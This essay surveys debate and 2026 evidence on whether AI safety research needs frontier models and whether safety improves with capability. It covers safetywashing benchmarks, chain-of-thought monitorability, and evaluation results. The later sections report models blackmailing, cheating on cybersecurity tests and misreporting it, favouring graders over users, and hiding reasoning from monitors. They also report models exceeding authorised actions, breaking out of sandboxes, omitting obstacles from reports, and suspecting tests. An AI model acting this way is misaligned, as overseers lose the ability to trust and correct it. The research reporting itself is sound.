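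- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

The argument that some safety methods need the largest models weakens with time, because a technique that needs them one year may work on much smaller ones a few years later. The argument about studying how models change as they grow calls for models of many sizes, including small ones. The other two arguments are harder to answer. Nobody can test whether overseers would catch a model that lies skilfully until such a model exists.

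Even so, Anthropic planned to do some of this work on small models. It proposed training tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and then studying them. Its interpretability researchers had also made progress on small language models.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it also feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with models far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic sorts its projects into capabilities research, methods for training aligned models, and work that checks whether those methods succeed, and it generally does not publish the capabilities research. So it treats safety and capabilities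 as different concepts but argues that progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023. He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Deliberately increasing that ratio requires telling the two kinds of progress apart, so Altman presumably meant that they are closely linked rather than identical.

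The draft that Altman had sent to Nate Soares of MIRI for comment did not include the sentence about the ratio. Soares had replied that humanity would die if capabilities kept outpacing alignment by anything like the current ratio.

By 2026 OpenAI put more emphasis on AI as a researcher. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They argue that alignment is also a hard research problem, so their researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes alongside them. But they also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and alignment can keep up. This partly revises the 2023 position, because slowing down can help alignment keep up only if alignment research can advance for a while without stronger models.

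### The case for more time

In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares agreed with Altman that safety and capabilities are often connected, but disagreed about what follows. He thought that if capabilities progress stopped at once, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do, such as understanding what happens inside existing models. They could do this work without advancing the frontier, and could keep private any discoveries that might help others advance it.

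MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky made a similar argument about time in March 2023, writing in TIME that capabilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had then. According to an excerpt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long, or 30 years or more. He added that researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but would not survive a failed attempt with superhuman AI.

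The 30-year figure is a guess based on one loose comparison. Researchers spent much of those 60 years on approaches that did not work and on computers far slower than today's. Safety researchers might be luckier or have a harder problem.

Some research also takes a long time however many people work on it. One critic of the companies imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can share out 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of continuous thought. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. If capabilities research brings AGI forward by two years, all four will be unsolved when it arrives, even if the same research helped to finish the other 900 person-years early. This is an argument against judging a project by whether it adds more to safety than to capabilities, because faster progress on one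 kind of safety work doesn't make up for lost time on the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since gone further. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the current approach to AI as a dead end for alignment, even if it works well for capabilities. They think people could in principle build an aligned superintelligence, but only with different formal tools and a much better understanding of what they were doing. If they are right, a stronger model of the present kind helps researchers understand an approach that won't lead to alignment. Anthropic would answer that theorists have a poor record of predicting what AI systems will be like, and that companies are building this kind of AI anyway.

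Safety research may need more capable models without needing them soon. Hurrying to build them makes sense only if researchers have little left to learn from current models, or if somebody else is about to build the stronger ones. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* accepts that speeding up AI could occasionally be justified, but argues that this needs much better evidence than people usually offer. It lists two common justifications: that others will soon do the same work anyway, and that a slow build-up of capabilities prevents a sudden jump later. Neither is a claim that safety researchers need the stronger models.

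### Commercial interest

A company that sells access to frontier models has a commercial incentive to believe that safety requires building them. In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, which all push towards going faster. Soares suspected that OpenAI's plan to keep releasing models and learn from them was a rationalization for doing work its staff enjoyed.

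In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI to an oil company that has no plans to stop pumping but promises to do an amazing job on the climate later. He argued that even if the company's managers were honest, their interests might lead them to wait for final proof that the crisis was real, and that this proof would never come.

AI companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion that safety research needs more capable models, but that doesn't make it false, and people without that interest have reached it too. The forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* includes the argument that an aligned AI may need a human-like understanding of what other people think and want. If so, alignment researchers would have to wait until capabilities researchers had learned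 how to build that ability. Still, the companies' interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

### What 477 papers and posts needed

In 2026 one researcher tested both views against the published record. The dataset contains 521 contributions to AI safety from 2019 to 2025, both papers and blog posts, taken from three yearly reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6, read each one and scored how much its main result depended on capable models. It could not score 44 of them for lack of evidence. The other 477 came out as follows:

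| Score | What the main result needed | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model at all | Definitions and proofs about systems that exploit badly specified rewards | 12.4% |
| 2 | A model below the frontier | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama-2-7B-chat and two older models | 52.0% |
| 3 | A weaker model was enough, but stronger ones improved the work | Tests of whether AI agents would resort to blackmail | 32.9% |
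| 4 | A frontier model | Teaching OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before it answers | 2.7% |

A paper did not get a 4 just for using a frontier model. The blackmail tests included some of the best models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, also blackmailed in 79% of the main trials, so the researchers could have made the discovery without the best models.

Only 13 of the 477 contributions needed a frontier model, while 307 (64.4%) neither needed one nor gained much from stronger models. This favours the critics' view that safety research does not generally require the best models. Stronger models improved the other 157 contributions, which favours the companies' milder claim that capability is useful.

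Highly cited papers depended more on model capability. The researcher picked out the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, which came to 96 scored papers. Of these, 7.3% needed a frontier model, stronger models improved another 47.9%, and the remaining 44.8% fell into neither group. Papers with at least one author at a frontier company made up 36.3% of the dataset but 52.0% of the highly cited group. This is the best evidence in the dataset for the companies' view, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Papers from famous companies may attract more citations whatever their quality, and readers may be more interested in results about models they use. Even among the companies' own papers, 47.3% scored 1 or 2.

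Of the papers the researcher could classify by model use, 64.2% used both openly downloadable and closed models, compared with 72.0% of the highly cited ones. Few papers in either group used only closed models. Being able to repeat an experiment on many models seems to matter more than having access to the newest ones.

The differences between subfields were larger still:

| Subfield | Result |
|---|---|
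| Theory | All 43 contributions scored 1 or 2 |
| Interpretability | 86.5% of 104 contributions scored 1 or 2 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 62.5% scored 3, the only subfield where most did |
| Control and monitoring | 8.9% scored 4, the highest share of any subfield |

The interpretability result supports Soares, who had listed work on understanding models among the things researchers could do during a pause. The results for evaluations and control seem to support the companies more. A system for supervising untrustworthy models is hard to test on a model too weak to get around any supervision. But evaluators need new models partly because companies keep releasing them. A pause that stopped new models from appearing would also postpone the need to test them.

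Dependence on capable models rose in 2023 and then levelled off. Before 2023, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chatbots gave researchers something new to study, and then stayed between 61.3% and 64.8%. The share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, although the 2025 figure represents only about five of 268 contributions.

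This trend supports the critics less than it appears to, because the scores measure only whether a project needed the best model of its day, not whether it needed the capabilities progress of earlier years. DeepSeek-R1 was below the frontier in 2025, but nobody had a model that good in 2021. The blackmail tests clearly needed that earlier progress. A researcher with only 2021 models could still have proved theorems about rewards, but could not have watched an AI agent plan blackmail. The dataset is good evidence that much safety work could continue during a pause, but it does little to show that past capabilities progress contributed nothing.

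The labels are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with the language model on five. The other five differed by one level, always between 2 and 3, and the language model had given the higher score in four of them. The estimated share of work that stronger models improved may therefore be too high. To test the 2.7% figure, the researcher had the language model score the same 100 contributions under three sets of instructions. The share that needed a frontier model was 5% under instructions that favoured the companies' view, and 0% under both the standard instructions and those that favoured the critics' view. The figure is therefore probably small wherever one sets the threshold for needing a frontier model.

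A more serious gap is that the dataset cannot include unpublished work inside AI companies, which is the most likely to need frontier models. The data also cannot show causation, because they cover only the research people did with the models they had and leave out what they would have done with better models or more time. If Yudkowsky is right that most current research is on the wrong track, the number of papers is weak evidence about whether the hardest problems need stronger models.

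### Carlsmith's model and the argument against racing

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, has proposed a simple model that connects time with capability, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their case against racing. The *capability frontier* is the level of capability a developer has reached, and the *safety range* is the highest level it can handle safely. A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays below its safety range. For example, a developer that can handle level 5 is safe at level 4, but it has to wait for research to extend its range before it builds a level 6 model.

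In Carlsmith's model, capabilities research moves the frontier and safety research extends the range. The model also includes *risk evaluation*, which means measuring and forecasting where the frontier and the range are, and *capability restraint*, which is the ability to stop or slow down when the frontier gets too close to the edge of the range.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research evaluates risk by testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for hidden goals and forecasting progress. This research loses most of its value if a developer cannot stop when it reveals a danger. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models also depend on being able to stop, because they work only up to a certain level of capability. A race makes stopping harder, and so reduces the value of existing safety research.

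They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before stronger ones replace it. As a result, they will have made less progress by the time the frontier reaches any given level of capability.

This holds even if the companies are right that stronger models make research more productive. Let *r*(*c*) be the speed at which researchers extend the safety range when the best models are at level *c*, and let *v* be the speed of the frontier. When the frontier reaches level *C*, the safety range is

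$$S(C) = S_0 + \frac{1}{v}\int_0^C r(c)\,dc$$

where *S*₀ is the range at the start. Doubling *v* halves everything that research has added to *S*₀, however steeply *r* rises with capability. Depending on capable models is therefore not in itself a reason to reach them sooner.

It does affect when a pause would help most. Suppose researchers make 1 unit of progress a year with models at level 1, 2 units at level 2 and 4 units at level 3:

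| Pace | Years at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Total years | Safety progress before level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Race | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Race with an early pause | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Race with a late pause | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 15 |

The late pause achieves more than the steady pace and takes a year less. If stronger models make safety research much more productive, a company could reasonably want to develop models quickly now and pause just before they become dangerous.

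Stopping at that point is difficult. Competitors may be close behind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies cannot yet prevent well-resourced states from stealing their models. If a developer paused at level 3, someone else might use its work to build level 4. A late pause also doesn't help with problems that need 25 years of thought, and it requires the developer to know where level 4 is.

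The calculation assumes that a race affects only how fast the frontier advances. A race might also bring more money and people into safety research, which would raise *r*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to assign most of their people and AI systems to capabilities work.

They also argue that technical alignment research would not be enough even if racing sped it up. Aligned AI could still help a malicious group seize power, or provoke a country afraid of falling behind into starting a war. Reducing those risks takes laws and treaties, which stronger models do little to speed up.

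Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect of these risks with payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing might say each gets 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added danger. Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The arguments about safety research therefore make a race look worse but don't remove the temptation to join one. To remove it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on deterrence and cooperation, which could change what the other country does.

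Some people at AI companies now want more restraint on capabilities. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can slow down while competing, at least briefly, but judging by their request, many of these employees don't expect voluntary pauses to be enough.

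### AI systems as safety researchers

More recently, the companies have argued that safety researchers will need help from AI to keep up with capabilities research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many in 2025. That is still a small part of AI research. If AI systems speed up capabilities research while people do safety research by hand, safety research will fall further behind.

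Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than humans. He hopes to first build a model that is as good at alignment research as its human colleagues and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, which he considers a much easier problem. That model could then work on aligning smarter systems. Soares objects that such a plan basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned. A misaligned assistant could do poor work on purpose, which would be hardest to notice for the people who most needed its help.

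AI systems already do some of this work. Transformer reports that current frontier models can write code for alignment research when given a description and some human supervision. In the 2026 dataset, stronger models also did much of the experimental work, such as classifying and generating data.

This supports the companies' claim that capable models are useful to safety researchers, but it doesn't show whether they need stronger ones. During a pause, researchers could keep using existing models.

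Programmers can run their code, see whether it works and try again, but researchers get no such quick feedback on their choice of what to work on. If models' judgement about research improves automatically with their general capabilities, companies can expect a later model to have it. If it doesn't, people will have to find out separately how to train it, perhaps using current models. This judgement probably matters more than running experiments for the work that takes longest, which is finding the right concepts for a problem nobody yet understands.

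The same difference could make AI speed up capabilities research first. One forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because they offer clearer signs of success and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecaster spent about a week on the forecast and considers it very uncertain. If it is right, the first models able to do research would widen the gap that companies hope to close with them, unless the companies reserved much of the models' time for safety.

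## Do AI models become safer as they become more capable?

If safety rose automatically with capability, companies could assume that every more capable model was also safer, and safety researchers would have much less to do. One way to check is to give many models both capability and safety tests and see whether the scores rise together.

In an early version of this check, Hendrycks and Mazeika compared image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, with how well the classifiers detected anomalies, such as images unlike those in their training data. More accurate classifiers generally detected anomalies better, so a researcher who worked only on accuracy would have improved anomaly detection too. But they also found that researchers could improve anomaly detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

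Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a much broader study of language models. It examined whether common safety tests measure anything apart from general capabilities.

### A single score for capability

Ren and colleagues began with 12 standard capability tests on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They collected scores for 26 chat models and, separately, for 27 *base models*, which predict text but have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of the results:

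$$C_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i,12}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models. It would have accounted for 100% if all 12 tests had ranked and spaced the models identically, and only about 8% in a large sample if the tests had nothing in common. So a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at mathematics too. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

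Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models that come 1st to 5th in capability come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

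For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. They turned every safety score round where necessary, so that higher always meant safer. The chat models gave these results:

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
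| Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions used in research on overseeing AI (two tests) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with older kinds of misleading or altered text (three tests) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Calibration, by one measure | 0.20 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
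| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help someone build weapons (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests correlate closely with capability. A company could raise its score on those tests just by training a larger model. The researchers use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such a gain as progress in safety. They found similar results when they compared safety scores with the amount of computing power used in training instead of with capability. For the test of misconceptions, for example, the correlation was 0.83.

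Tests with similar names could give very different results. There are two common ways to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One looks only at the gap between them. The other, the *Brier score*, in its simplest form averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Suppose three models each state the same confidence every time:

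| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and model C is overconfident, yet C has the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

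BBQ, a test of social bias, has a similar problem. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, and a biased model may answer them with a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. A second type of question supplies the information, so it mostly tests reading comprehension, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other developers have reported results on the second type as evidence of safety.

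### How much the correlations prove

A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answers is better off if it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve in later models, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. This advice about research priorities is similar to Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule that research should improve safety more than it improves capabilities.

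Even when safety scores correlate strongly with capability, the most capable models can still be unsafe. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, fail 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30% of the questions on a safety test. The rank correlation between capability and safety is 1, but the best model still fails 30% of the questions.

A safety score may rise with capability across existing models even if some method can improve it separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika found for anomaly detection. Similarly, taller people tend to weigh more, but people can lose weight without getting shorter. Researchers could isolate that method's effect by testing the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that this would prevent safetywashing, because others tend to drop such precautions once a test becomes popular. They cite research on damaged images, where early measures accounted for a model's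 general accuracy but later work moved away from them.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The two tests from oversight research are sets of hard questions that researchers use to study whether a person can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than the person does. A model's own score on these questions doesn't measure how well anyone can oversee it, so the score's high correlation with capability is unsurprising. A high correlation is also unsurprising for users' votes for the better of two answers, which depend on knowledge and clear writing as well as good intentions. These results show that the tests fail to separate alignment from capability, but not that the two are the same.

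The negative correlations for weapons knowledge are almost true by definition. A model gets a safer score by answering fewer questions correctly, so one that knows more about most subjects will usually score as less safe. The result still matters because that knowledge could help an attacker. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that an evaluator may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon. But a model may know how to do something harmful and still refuse to help, which a test of knowledge alone would miss.

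Finally, 26 models is a small sample. The test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals had a correlation of 0.33, which Ren and colleagues count as low. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6 even if the models were independent, and they aren't, since several come from the same developers and share methods and training data. The correlations near 0.8 or −0.8 are much more certain than those closer to zero.

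### Checks with newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They set aside eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format distorted the results. They then checked whether tests of the same thing ranked the models similarly.

The results partly support Ren and colleagues. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The BBQ accuracy score was more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Desai and colleagues illustrate why with a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer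 is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The BBQ accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Desai and colleagues also found a problem that Ren and colleagues' method can't detect. Tests of the same safety property often ranked models differently, and for refusal and bias, correlations between tests were frequently near or below zero. A test that correlates weakly with capability may therefore measure a separate safety property, or only something peculiar to that test. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similarly two tests ranked models than whether the tests had the same subject.

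They got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the disagreement between safety tests is not limited to older models. But their comparison of different subjects does not remove the general ability that all the capability tests share, so it only partly replicates the 2024 analysis.

The correlation between capability and safety has been less stable for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation across 21 models was −0.44, which suggests that more capable models behaved worse. After they added 19 newer models, it was −0.16 across all 40 and 0.07 among the new models alone. The change from −0.44 to −0.16 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from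 −0.25 to 0.78.

An earlier apparent trade-off disappeared more clearly when the sample grew from seven models to 18. Among the seven, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the 18, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A relationship between safety and capability found in a handful of models can therefore easily disappear in a larger group.

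The developer often made more difference than capability. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and the safety score below, from a test called AgentHarm, runs from 0 to 1:

| Model | GPQA | Avoiding harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 44% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 0.78 |
| Nova Pro | 47% | 0.75 |

Mistral Large had nearly as much scientific knowledge as the larger Llama model but completed much more of the harmful tasks. The small Llama model had the best safety score of the 18 models, but that may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A more capable model that attempted the same harmful tasks would score worse.

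### Guessing and cheating

Some of the clearest differences between similarly capable models are in what they do when they don't know something. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed, instead of admitting they did not know, on factual questions they could not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

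Those models were all near the frontier, so capability can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Carbon at a lower setting. But a gap this large probably reflects how the companies train their models.

Capability still affects how many wrong answers a user sees. Suppose one model can correctly answer 500 of 1,000 questions and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, declining the others. It makes 55 errors. A model that gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly would need to get about 907 right to make as few errors. A company could reduce errors either by adding to the model's knowledge or by training it to decline more often when it lacks the answer. The second would help most with obscure questions, where extra knowledge is hardest to add.

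Stronger models were also no more likely to cheat than weaker ones in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and ran each model 475 times. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers or working around restrictions. AISI attributed the differences between models mainly to training and alignment. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate link between capability and cheating, but the results show that these models' capability had not removed the problem. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

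Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, because a model that finds the answer online looks better at the task than it is. AISI expects cheating to become more worrying as models improve, since stronger models could find new ways to cheat or hide it better. If so, the danger would grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

### Reasoning without visible steps

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI depends on monitorability partly because, by its own account, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

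Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without showing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

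According to AISI's account of its research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, although they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

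The evidence had looked reassuring only months earlier. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on a study in which OpenAI and several universities gave models instructions about their reasoning as well as their answers. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more than ten times worse. OpenAI called the low scores good news because a model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't disguise it either.

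GPT-6 Astra did not fit that pattern. It followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI measured these three models on reasoning of similar length, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with the March figures. The change illustrates why a trend across past models is weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI had warned in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that changes in training or further scaling might make written reasoning less useful to monitors.

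Capability explains part of the decline. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But according to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's researchers also attribute the loss of transparency to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a company that answers millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the stronger one.

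This is the kind of safety-performance trade-off that race models describe, and it means the decline is partly a choice. Silent reasoning is not evidence of bad intentions, though. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no more successful at avoiding detection. But overseers now have less information if a model does behave badly, so the same model can become less safe to use even if its goals stay the same.

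Reading a model's reasoning does not always help either. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a British simulation in which one model checked another for violations. The checking model missed more violations when it saw the other model's full reasoning as well as its actions, perhaps because the reasoning made bad actions sound plausible. In other experiments, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

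### Learning to please the grader

Comparing different companies' models makes it hard to tell what causes a change. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoided this problem by studying versions of one model, OpenAI's o3, from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring its work wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

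For example, a student may learn that an examiner gives marks for long essays even though the teacher asked for short ones. If the student cares about marks, they will write long essays. More practice with that examiner could make the student a better writer, but it could also make them more attentive to the examiner's taste, which doesn't help the teacher.

This is stronger evidence about training than a correlation across models, because the developer and the starting model stay the same. It shows that a company can't assume that more of the training that improves a model's performance will also bring it closer to what its users want. It isn't evidence that capability itself makes models please graders, since the training may have caused both changes, and it doesn't show how a released model behaves after safety training.

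Paul Christiano is more worried because he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a fall in detected cheating could mean either that models cheat less or that their cheating is harder to detect.

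### Fewer unsafe actions and more suspicion of tests

A newer model can improve on some safety measures and get worse on others. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. It also resisted jailbreaks better. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to go beyond what testers had authorised. In one set of simulated cybersecurity tasks, it carried out a complete attack outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when testers stated more explicitly what was off limits.

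GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor by some measures and less safe by others. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the newer model was less resistant to jailbreaks, then adjusted what it refuses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may even mean alignment is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

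Anthropic reported a much larger improvement in November 2026. It deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model, did so in 3.3%, so the fall probably has more to do with changes in training than with capability.

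AISI's results for Mythos 5.2 look different from Anthropic's because AISI mainly measured what the model can do, while Anthropic measured what it tends to do. A model can be less inclined than earlier models to break out of a sandbox and still be better at it. AISI told models to try to escape weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. A version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in most runs, but when it did try, it avoided detection more often than earlier models had.

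Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than that of its other recent models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

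A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *r* be the share of test scenarios in which a model acts unsafely, and *q* the share in which it suspects a test. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so all its unsafe actions happen in the other scenarios. Its rate of unsafe actions when it suspects nothing is then at most

$$\frac{r}{1-q}$$

With *r* at 3.1%, this upper limit is 6.2% if the model is suspicious half the time, 31% if it is suspicious 90% of the time, and about 78% if it is suspicious 96% of the time. The 96% figure comes from a different test, so 78% may not be the limit for Anthropic's result. The true rate could also be lower than the limit, and suspicion might even make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the scenario is real. But if a model is nearly always suspicious, a low rate of unsafe actions is very weak evidence of what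 it does when it isn't.

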